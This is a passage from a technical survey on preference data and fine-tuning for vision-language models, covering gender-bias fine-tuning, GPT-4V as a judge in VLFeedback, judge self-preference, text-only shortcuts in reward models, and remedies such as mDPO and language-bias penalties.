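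The loss has no term for gender. It rewards the model for giving "yes" and "no" equal probability whoever is in the picture, so fine-tuning closes the gap between men and women by making the model undecided about everyone. This result is less satisfying than it looks. The model may still associate women with nursing, and the association could reappear in a question with a different format. The loss also doesn't teach the model to answer "unsure". The team avoided that target because the models rarely gave it much probability to begin with.

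The results also varied between models. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the measured bias for skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five. It increased the bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did.

Removing a bias through fine-tuning also does not show where the bias began. Suppose a model's odds of saying that nursing suits a person are four times as high for women as for men. Fine-tuning that equalizes those odds would work equally well whether the difference came from text pretraining, the vision encoder or earlier instruction data.

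### Looking for the source of gender bias

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) compared a model before and after instruction tuning. They first generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers whose gender was not visible. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models tested almost always used neutral words. When forced to guess the person's gender, all four called the hairdressers male at least 88% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

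A model can associate hairdressing with women, as models did in the earlier audit, and still guess that a hairdresser is a man. Suppose the model starts with odds of 20 to 1 that an unidentified worker is a man, and seeing a hair salon divides those odds by 3. The odds that the hairdresser is a man are still almost 7 to 1.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then measured whether the model's internal representation of each picture was closer to words such as "father" or to words such as "wife". For florists, hairdressers and several other occupations, the representation was closer to the female words in the middle layers, but much or all of this difference disappeared before the output. Qwen2-VL-7B already showed a milder form of this loss before instruction tuning. They conclude that pretraining created the pattern and later training amplified it. This is only one pair of models, and associations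 inside a model may not translate directly into its answers.

Pretraining data are a plausible source of gender bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a very large collection of web images and found that how often concepts appeared together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. This correlation is only indirect evidence about LLaVA and Pangea, because their vision encoder is OpenAI's version of CLIP, which was trained on a different, private collection of images.

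Small fine-tuning sets may still add a gender skew. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two versions of language models on image captions labelled with emotions, one on captions only about men and the other on captions only about women. The two versions then predicted markedly different emotions for the same 1,000 captions with all mention of gender removed. But each training set had only 200 examples, so the mix of emotions may also have differed by chance. Training several models on different random samples of captions about the same gender would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

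## VLFeedback: GPT-4V as the judge of other models' answers

A teacher model can also shape a student by judging answers instead of writing them. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) built VLFeedback, the first large dataset of AI-judged preferences for vision-language models. They had GPT-4V score answers from a dozen models, then used the scores to train a model called Silkie with DPO.

### How GPT-4V scored the answers

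Li and colleagues collected 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. About two thirds came from LLaVA-Instruct, LRV-Instruction and SVIT, three datasets that language models had written from text descriptions of images. The rest included questions about documents and medical images, and about 2,100 requests meant to provoke unsafe answers.

For each instruction, they drew at least four models at random from a pool of 12 and had them answer. The pool contained GPT-4V itself and 11 open models, such as LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat. GPT-4V then looked at the image and four answers together, and gave each answer three scores from 1 to 5, with reasons:

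- *Helpfulness* is how well the answer addresses the request and adds useful information.
- *Visual faithfulness* is how well it matches the image.
- *Ethical considerations* cover safety, privacy, fairness and harm.

Li and colleagues compared every two answers to the same instruction and marked the one with the higher average score as preferred. They dropped ties, which left 399,400 pairs. Each of the 82,400 instructions had four answers, enough for six pairs, so there could have been about 494,000 pairs. GPT-4V therefore seems to have given both answers the same average score in about a fifth of them.

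Averaging the scores lets helpfulness make up for invented details. Nine of the 12 models averaged above 4.6 for ethics, so helpfulness and faithfulness must have decided most pairs. An answer that scores two points higher than its rival for helpfulness and one point lower for faithfulness still wins. These two scores also had similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced GPT-4V's rating of its faithfulness.

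### The human-labelled alternatives

Two earlier datasets used human labels. For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues had crowdworkers choose which of two replies contained fewer hallucinations. For RLHF-V, people corrected the false segments of a model's answers, and the corrected version became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Nguyen and colleagues class these corrections as a fine-grained form of human ranking.

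| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | What the labels cover | Cost per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | People | 10,000 | Visual faithfulness | $0.50 |
| RLHF-V | People | 1,400 | Visual faithfulness | Not given |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | 82,400 | Helpfulness, faithfulness, ethics | $0.004 |

At these prices, all of VLFeedback's labels cost about $330, while LLaVA-RLHF's cost about $5,000 for an eighth as many samples. A VLFeedback sample also contains 12 scores, not a single choice. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the saving at a factor of 45 instead of the 125 that these prices imply.)

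The human datasets are narrower, and this affects the models trained on them. In Li and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-RLHF's score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to detect hallucination, rose from 1.76 to 2.05 after preference training, but its perception score on MME fell from 1,316 to 1,203.

RLHF-V has one clear advantage over VLFeedback. It pairs each answer with a corrected version that keeps most of the wording, so the two differ little in length and tone. The answers in a VLFeedback pair usually come from different models and can differ in length, tone, detail and accuracy at the same time. If GPT-4V's ratings favor any of these qualities, the model trained on those ratings can learn the same preference.

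### What 76% agreement can hide

To check GPT-4V's labels, Li and colleagues asked volunteers to compare 200 pairs of answers using the same guidelines. GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, and people agreed with each other just as often. On 200 pairs from the unsafe requests, the rates were 71% and 69%. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can reliably stand in for human annotators.

Equal agreement rates do not mean that GPT-4V and people make the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each person picks it with probability $a$, making mistakes at random. Two people then agree with probability

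$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

This is 0.76 when $a$ is about 0.86. A judge that agrees with these people 76% of the time must also be right about 86% of the time, but its mistakes need not be random. Suppose the longer answer is the worse one in a fifth of the pairs. A judge that gets only 30% of those pairs right, and every other pair right, is also right 86% of the time:

$$0.2\times0.3+0.8\times1=0.86$$

This judge would pass the agreement test, but its labels would be bad training data. Its mistakes all favour long answers, so a student model trained on them would learn to prefer a long answer even when it is wrong. People's random mistakes make the labels noisier without favouring any style.

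The test is even less informative if people and GPT-4V share a weakness. When confidently stated details mislead both of them, their shared mistake raises the agreement rate.

The test also used only 200 pairs, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. If Li and colleagues sampled the 12 models evenly, only about 33 of these pairs included an answer by GPT-4V, which is too few to show whether it favoured its own answers.

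VLFeedback includes two cases in which every human annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In one, a model was asked for the main objects in a picture of a barn. GPT-4V gave higher scores to a rambling answer that wrongly called the picture black and white and, according to the annotators, invented ear tags. It identified the colour mistake but still gave the answer 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness. The other answer was a single sentence about a cow and a calf, which GPT-4V scored 1 on both measures because it judged that there was no calf.

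Newer judges often make this kind of mistake. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer more informative answers (those with more explanation, facts or context) even when they are wrong. In one example, the correct answer is that a photograph does not show a park's name. The judge preferred an answer that gave a name and claimed it was written on a bench, although the same model, when asked directly, could tell that the picture did not show the name.

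On a benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4o chose the same answer as people 66.5% of the time. It agreed with them 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. The overall figure is as high as it is because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs. With an even split, it would be about 56%.

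Hard questions cannot explain the 26.3%, because a judge that could not tell which answer was better would be right about half the time. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which answers were more informative, so its own preferences may have influenced both the categories and the judgements. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a gap of 41 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B had one of 60. Length is only part of the reason, because GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points, down from 59, when Zou and colleagues used pairs of similar length.

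The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference text before choosing. This raised GPT-4o's overall agreement with people to 75.8%. On pairs where the less informative answer was better, agreement rose substantially to 45.3%, but GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer in more than half of them.

These figures are for GPT-4o, so they don't show how many of GPT-4V's labels in VLFeedback are wrong. Li and colleagues do list a possible preference for wordy but inaccurate answers among their dataset's limitations.

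### Did GPT-4V favour its own answers?

GPT-4V gave its own answers an average score of 4.70. The next best model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, got 3.95, and Qwen-VL-Chat got 3.90. Some of this lead is surely real, because GPT-4V was much more capable than the open models of 2023. But the scores are not enough to determine how much, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may have favoured its own detailed style. The scores also don't simply track capability, since LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged only 3.06, well below the smaller 7B model.

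A judge may score its own answers highly because it favours them or because they are better. Telling these apart requires a second judgement of the same answers. For text models, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements that stand in for their true quality. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) use a panel of other models. They had 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, then had every model score all 54,000 captions.

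Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to the captions of model $i$. Koyama and colleagues adjust these scores in two steps:

1. They rescale each judge's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the 12 caption writers. This removes differences in how strict the judges are.
2. They then rescale each writer's scores in the same way across the 12 judges. This removes differences in quality, as far as the judges agree on them.

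$\tilde\Phi_{ii}$ measures how much more favorably a model judges its own captions than the panel does. Without self-preference, about half of the 12 values should be negative. All 12 were positive, whether or not the judges also saw human captions for comparison. The table shows three of the models.

| Judge | Self-preference, with human captions | Self-preference, without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
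| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |

This is good evidence that self-preference is common, but the numbers do not measure how many points a judge adds to its own scores, because their unit is the spread of opinion among the judges. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B stood out from the panel almost as much as the method allows. The difference in points could still be small if the other judges nearly agreed with each other.

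In one example from Koyama and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, although the caption described stacks of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. Most of the other judges scored this caption below their usual average. A strong model might also rate its own captions highly because it sees correct details that weaker judges miss, but that does not explain the score in this example.

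If GPT-4V resembled GPT-4o, whose self-preference was relatively mild, most of its lead in VLFeedback probably reflected better answers. I would not lean on this comparison too heavily, though, because

 the tests used one-sentence captions, and VLFeedback's longer answers leave more room for style. A direct check would be to have people or other models score the same VLFeedback answers and see how much of GPT-4V's lead remains.

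Judges can also favour related models. Koyama and colleagues found that models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reuse parts of its training pipeline. GPT-4V may likewise have favoured models trained on GPT-4's answers, such as LLaVA-1.5, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Combining several judges reduces the problem. Koyama and colleagues fitted a weighted mix of five models to human ratings. On the same scale, the mix's preference for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o itself. The mix matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did on one benchmark and slightly less well on another, but it requires running five models for every judgement.

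### "Longest wins" and "GPT-4V wins"

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4V's scores reflect more than a preference for long answers or for its own answers. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on three sets of preferences. The first used GPT-4V's scores and produced Silkie. In the second, the longest answer always won, and in the third, GPT-4V's answer always won, whatever its score. For comparison, they included SFT on GPT-4V's answers and on ShareGPT4V's captions. Higher scores are better in all the results.

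| Training | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| SFT on ShareGPT4V | 1527.4 | – | – | 45.9 | – | – |
| SFT on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| DPO, longest wins | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V wins | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
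| DPO, GPT-4V's scores (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |

Silkie improved on every benchmark, while both simple rules made the model worse on five of the six. GPT-4V's scores therefore contain useful information beyond length and authorship, but they could still be somewhat biased towards both. Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench were somewhat longer than the original model's, at 27.3 words compared with 22.3.

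The drop to 1210.0 overstates any loss in the model's visual perception. MME questions require a "yes" or "no", but the model trained on "GPT-4V wins" had learned GPT-4V's style so thoroughly that it tended to give detailed answers instead.

The example of the cheerful endings helps explain this, because the fitted reward gap grows without limit as one kind of answer's share of wins approaches 100%. When GPT-4V always wins, DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing the model further towards whatever distinguishes GPT-4V's answers. Li and colleagues found that the gap kept growing during training under both simple rules, whereas training on GPT-4V's scores stabilised.

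SFT on GPT-4V's answers did not cause the same collapse. The resulting model beat Silkie on MME perception, MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet, although SFT lowered the scores for cognition, mathematics and university-level questions. SFT trains the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers, while DPO exaggerates the differences between those answers and the others.

The SFT model's scores on MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet may be too high, because GPT-4 grades both tests. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports human ratings for a different model, Muffin. Tuning Muffin on GPT-4V's answers barely changed its overall hallucination rate (74.7% before, 75.3% after) but raised its rate of errors about objects from 33.6% to 45.2%. Training on RLHF-V's human corrections lowered these rates to 55.5% and 21.9%.

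Li and colleagues also compared their data with RLHF-V, using 1,400 pairs from each. The VLFeedback pairs improved MME perception and MM-Vet, while RLHF-V reduced hallucination but lowered MME cognition and MM-Vet. They take this as evidence that AI labels improve a model more broadly than human labels do. But the two sets contain different questions and answers, and RLHF-V targets only hallucination. The sample is less than 2% of VLFeedback's instructions, and in a separate test they found that using less than 20% of the dataset made almost no difference. A fair comparison of the labels would need people to label the same pairs.

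The safety results have a similar weakness. Training on the whole dataset barely changed the model's safety, because few of the instructions were unsafe requests. Training only on those requests raised its average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19 out of 10. But GPT-4V both labelled the training data and scored this test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to give answers that GPT-4V rates highly.

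### How a judge could learn GPT-4's style

Developers often train smaller models to act as judges, which could also spread a preference for GPT-4's style. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) studied this in text-only models. It includes 80 test cases in which the worse answer has a feature that judges tend to favor, such as greater length, precise-looking figures or a made-up summary of a text that the user forgot to include.

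Many judges did very badly. PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 chose correctly less than 20% of the time when the worse answer was longer. Park and colleagues suggest that the training data cause this. GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in the data, and its answers tend to be long, so a judge can learn to reward length and other features of GPT-4's style instead of correctness.

To counter this, they built 8,504 pairs in which the attractive answer is wrong. For some pairs, GPT-4 wrote a question similar to the original and answered that instead, producing a polished but off-topic answer. A weaker model or an existing dataset supplied the correct answer. For the other pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote answers with deliberate errors. Overall, GPT-4 wrote 88% of the wrong answers.

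Park and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B as a judge. Trained on 268,000 existing preference examples, it got 66.3% of the test cases right. Adding the new pairs raised this to 85.0%. On the missing-text cases, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 92.3%.

This fits the idea that judges learn to prefer GPT-4's style when its answers usually win and unlearn that preference when they lose. But the new pairs also give the judge practice at spotting errors, which Park and colleagues mention as another possible reason for the improvement. Some of the bias exists before any training as a judge. Llama 2 Chat 70B, an ordinary chat model, got none of the length cases right. Training Llama 3 on the existing preferences raised its accuracy on those cases from 23.5% to 76.5%, so ordinary preference data do not always teach judges to prefer longer answers. A cleaner test would train judges on the same questions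 and errors, changing only which model wrote the losing answers.

Park and colleagues warn that adding their pairs, in which GPT-4's answer loses, may introduce a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using them only alongside other preference data. When they used the pairs to adjust an existing reward model, its accuracy on the length cases rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, but its accuracy on cases where the wrong answer repeats a familiar saying or fact fell from 91.7% to 58.3%.

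## Reward models and preference training that ignore the image

If the wording of two answers reveals which one was preferred, a model can learn to predict the preference label from the text alone instead of learning which answer fits the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found such text-only shortcuts in three public preference datasets: VLFeedback, which uses GPT-4V's ratings; RLHF-V, which uses answers that people corrected; and POVID, in which GPT-4V inserted errors into correct answers.

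They trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B each time, and tested each model on new images from all three datasets. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
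| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on and 68.1% on the other kinds. The model trained on POVID scored perfectly on POVID but no better than chance on RLHF-V.

Dataset size does not explain these differences. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 5,000 instructions, the reward model trained on it still scored 68.3% on RLHF-V. The POVID model, trained on three times as many instructions, scored 47.8%.

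### Choosing the better answer without the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on the models' own data fell by only 1.2 points on average, to 99.5% for POVID and about 85% for the other two, so the text alone predicts most of the labels. To test whether models trained with images need them, they hid the images only during testing. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so these models hardly needed the images either.

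Guessing inflates such comparisons, because a model that sees nothing still gets some answers right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with images and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. The correction can matter a lot. On two benchmarks, a small model kept 83% and 85% of its raw accuracy without images, but only 27% and 66% of its accuracy above chance. For the reward models trained with images, the same formula gives 93%, so the shortcut is not an artefact of guessing.

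Some use of text is legitimate, however, because a judge can often tell from the text alone that an answer is rambling or misses the question. *BaseReward* (2025) also found that text-only preference data helps train multimodal reward models. A pattern is a shortcut if it stops working on other data. The reward models trained without images did well on their own datasets and poorly on the others, which suggests that much of what each had learned was specific to its own dataset.

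Li, Wen and colleagues tested whether the models with images relied on the same patterns by dividing each outside test set into pairs that the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Part of this gap would probably appear even if they did not rely on these patterns, since two models with the same starting weights and training data tend to fail on the same difficult or mislabelled pairs. Dividing the pairs by the mistakes of a second model trained with images would show how much of the gap comes from text.

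### How POVID's errors give themselves away

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced POVID in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, kept each original answer as the preferred one and had GPT-4V write a similar but wrong version as the rejected one. For descriptions, they suggested that GPT-4V add objects that often appear in such scenes, or change the objects' number, attributes or relations.

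One photograph shows two men and a television in a small boat. The preferred answer describes one man rowing and the other watching television. In the rejected answer, the men are "equipped with fishing poles", one of them is fishing, and both are watching television.

Anyone who sees the picture can reject the second answer because there are no fishing poles. But the text also contains a clue, because fishing poles are what one would expect in a boat, and GPT-4V had been asked to add things one would expect. After thousands of such pairs, a reward model could learn that an extra object typical of the scene marks the rejected answer. Li, Wen and colleagues describe a related clue, that the inserted errors often add descriptive details unrelated to the question. In one example, they slightly reworded both answers, and the reward models with and without images both scored the wrong answer higher.

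Yes-or-no questions may contain another clue. Most answers in LLaVA-Instruct affirm what is in the picture, so inserting an error will often change a "yes" to a "no". This happens in one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, which asks whether someone is standing next to water.

Answer length is a simpler possible shortcut, but whether longer answers are usually preferred depends on the dataset. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to choose the shorter answer would therefore be right on only about a third of RLHF-V's pairs.

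But length explains only a small part of the text-only accuracy. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right at most 68.5% of the time on POVID, while the text-only model reached 99.5%. Li, Wen and colleagues also tested the text-only models on subsets in which neither the preferred nor the rejected answers had a length advantage. Accuracy fell slightly but stayed high on all three datasets, so balancing length is not enough to remove the shortcut.

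POVID can be useful for training despite its shortcut. Zhou and colleagues used the pairs to train LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, and the share of its captions that named an absent object fell from 66.8% to 39.6%. Its score on POPE's questions about whether an object is present hardly changed (85.9 before, 86.0 after). A text-only habit could explain both results. A model that has learned not to add typical objects will make fewer mistakes in its captions even if it uses the image no more than before. That habit helps little on POPE, where the question names the object.

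### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues doubted that anyone could find and remove every shortcut in a dataset, so they changed how much each pair counts in training instead:

1. They start with two copies of the same reward model. The main copy sees the images, and the other sees only the text.
2. Both copies score the two answers in each training pair. This gives a loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the main copy and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the text-only copy, using the usual reward loss.
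3. The weight of the pair is

$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}$$

4. They multiply the main copy's loss by $w$ and update it. They treat $w$ as a fixed number in this step, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the weight.
5. After training, they discard the text-only copy.

Suppose the main copy gives the preferred answer in two pairs a probability of 80%, so its loss is 0.22 on each. In the first pair, the text-only copy gives the preferred answer 95%, so its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.19. In the second, the text-only copy gives it 30%, so its loss is 1.20 and the weight is 0.84. The second pair therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as the first.

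The weight depends on how the two copies compare, not just on how easy the text makes the choice. If both copies have learned a shortcut equally well, the weight is one half. Li, Wen and colleagues show that the typical weight is roughly $1/(2-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the uncertainty remaining after the text that the image removes. This ranges from one half, when the image removes none of it, to 1, when the image removes all of it. So the method shifts attention towards the image but does not stop the model from learning shortcuts.

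Even so, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own data fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller reward models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, improved by 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets.

The reweighted reward models were also better at selecting answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, and a reward model selected one. With the ordinary RLHF-V reward model, the selected answers scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, worse than the 43.4 InternVL2-8B scored without any selection. With reweighting, they scored 44.5. Reweighting improved the results for all three training datasets on all three benchmarks, although some of the gains were small.

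### DPO with and without images

DPO learns from the same kind of pairs and can pick up the same shortcuts. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs. When they removed all the images from the pairs, the model scored as well on MMHal-Bench as it did after normal DPO, or slightly better. But normal DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement for the images to explain.

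Their remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. The rejected image $v_l$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original $v_w$, and the added loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,v_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,v_l)}\right)$$

The wording is identical on both sides of each image pair, so the model cannot use it to tell which side is preferred. The method also adds a term, called an anchor, that keeps DPO from making the preferred answer less likely than before. With both changes, Bunny's score rose to 2.96. The image pairs mattered more than the anchor, since the score was 2.50 with only the image pairs and 2.36 with only the anchor. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the picture, from 1.50 to 4.17. On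 another benchmark, however, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects present, down from 74.1% after normal DPO, so some of its accuracy came from saying less.

### Measuring gains with and without the image

As described earlier, Chen and Li found nearly identical curves for the gains with and without the image when they tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with SFT. The two gains are

$$\mathcal{R}=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)\qquad\quad \mathcal{B}=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

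For SFT, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before instruction tuning. For DPO, it is the model after SFT. Chen and Li call $\mathcal{B}$ the language bias.

During DPO on RLHF-V, the gain for the preferred answers was even larger when the model was given only the text than when it was also given the image. Chen and Li take this and the matching SFT curves as evidence that training improves the model's use of text at the expense of the image.

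The SFT curves are weaker evidence than the DPO ones. Subtracting the two gains gives

$$\mathcal{R}-\mathcal{B}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The terms on the right measure how much the image helps predict the answer after and before training, respectively. If $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are equal, the image helps as much after training as it did before.

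Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −80 with the image and −100 without it, and SFT raises these to −50 and −70. Both gains are 30, so the curves coincide, but the image still makes the answer $e^{20}$ times as likely. A model can therefore have matching curves and still use the image. The match shows only that SFT did not increase that use. In the DPO run, the text-only gain was larger, so the image had become less useful for predicting the preferred answer, which is better evidence of a growing language bias.

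The gap also depends on the model. When Chen and Li ran DPO on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gain with the image exceeded the text-only gain by a wider margin than for LLaVA-1.5.

### Two penalties on text-only gains

Chen and Li propose one penalty for each stage of training. For SFT, they add a small multiple of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LBR}}=|\mathcal{B}|$$

to the loss. This language bias regularization (LBR) keeps the model's text-only predictions close to what they were before tuning. A model that starts DPO has already been through SFT, so for DPO they use a stronger term, the language bias penalty (LBP):

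$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LBP}}=-\log\sigma(-\beta\mathcal{B})$$

This keeps falling as $\mathcal{B}$ drops below zero, so it pushes the model to make the answer less likely without the image than it was at the start.

LBR raised 14 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 16 benchmark scores, mostly by less than a point. The improvement was clearest when people checked 100 long descriptions from each model. They counted 155 errors without LBR and 121 with it. For DPO, they counted 137 without LBP and 83 with it, in descriptions of about the same length. Ordinary DPO had reduced the number of invented objects but increased almost every other kind of error, as one would expect if the model had learned which words to avoid rather than what the picture showed.

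Neither penalty ensures that the model uses the image's content, because both apply only when the image is missing. A model could satisfy them by detecting whether an image is present, and then follow the usual text patterns whenever one is. Swapping in mismatched images and checking how far the answers' probabilities fall would test for this.

The benefit of LBP also varied with the training data. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on MMHal-Bench after DPO with an anchor like mDPO's, with and without LBP.

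| Preference pairs | Score without LBP | Score with LBP | Hallucination rate without LBP | Hallucination rate with LBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 2.42 | 2.91 | 54% | 43% |
| VLFeedback, 1,000 | 2.39 | 2.42 | 56% | 54% |
| VLFeedback, 10,000 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 47% | 46% |
| VLFeedback, 30,000 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 41% | 39% |

LBP made a large difference on RLHF-V, but on VLFeedback it raised the score by at most 0.05, which could easily be chance on a test of 96 questions.

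### Is the data or the training objective to blame?

Li, Wen and colleagues stress shortcuts in the datasets, but add that models tend to learn easy features first. Chen and Li blame the training objective, which rewards the model for making an answer more probable, whether or not it used the image to do so. They argue that the data cannot be the main cause because models trained on very different datasets show language bias. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data come from 11 sources, VLFeedback's answers from 12 models and RLHF-V's corrections from people.

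Even varied datasets can all let a model succeed without the image, though their shortcuts may differ. Li, Wen and colleagues could predict about 85% of the labels from text alone in datasets including VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

Chen and Li also added 160,000 human captions from PixMo to the SFT data and found that LBR still helped. On MMHal-Bench, LBR alone raised the score from 2.07 to 2.10, the captions alone raised it to 2.23, and the two together raised it to 2.36. Chen and Li do not report the curves for $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the human captions reduced the bias itself.

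In another test, freezing the vision encoder during SFT barely changed the bias curves, so training the encoder is unlikely to cause the bias. The test does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because both stayed the same.

The comparison between datasets by Li, Wen and colleagues is better evidence about the data. They kept the starting model and the loss fixed, and the choice of training data changed accuracy on RLHF-V by about 20 points. But in their reweighting experiment they changed only the loss, and accuracy rose by 10 points. So the data and the loss can each make a large difference, which makes sense if a shortcut needs both a pattern in the text that predicts the label and a loss that the model can reduce by using that pattern.

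A direct test would use preference data in which the text alone can't predict the preferred answer. For example, a photograph of a brown bear and one of a polar bear could share the same question and the same two answers, "brown" and "white". Each answer is preferred once and rejected once, so a text-only model can do no better than 50%. If ordinary DPO learned to use the image on such data, the shortcuts in existing datasets would be the main problem. If it still struggled, the main problem would be the objective or the model. Nobody seems to have run this test at the scale of VLFeedback.

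### Changing the preference data

In datasets like VLFeedback, the preferred answer often comes from a stronger model, so its style can reveal the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, tried to remove this likely shortcut. For each question, they picked one model at random to write all the candidate answers. GPT-5.2, which was given a reference answer, then scored the candidates both together and separately, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which the two rankings agreed.

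A reward model trained on 317,000 pairs from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' dataset scored 78.9% on three benchmarks combined, compared with 72.7% for one trained on the same number of pairs from VLFeedback. This is a fair comparison of the datasets as a whole, but it does not show that removing style differences caused the gain, because the new dataset also used a newer judge with access to reference answers. The researchers tested the effect of several other steps, but not of using a single model per question, and they did not report how well a text-only model could predict their labels.

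The method can also bring back a style difference. When all the candidate answers to a question were poor, a proprietary model wrote a better one using the reference answer. The choice of proprietary model varied, but in these pairs the preferred answer still always comes from a different model than the rejected one.

They then added five public datasets, including POVID and VLFeedback. Adding them unchanged lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding cleaned versions raised it to 80.5%. They cleaned the data by flipping or removing labels that several models disagreed with and keeping pairs that their own reward model already ranked correctly. This should help with wrong labels, but it would not remove POVID's shortcut, because most of the dataset's labels are correct and any model that has learned the shortcut will produce the same ones.

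Another part of their data comes closer to the bear test. They showed the model two generated pictures for the same prompt and had it score statements such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2". The order of the pictures was random, so the model couldn't tell from the text whether a statement was true. Adding 133,000 of these pairs raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.4%.

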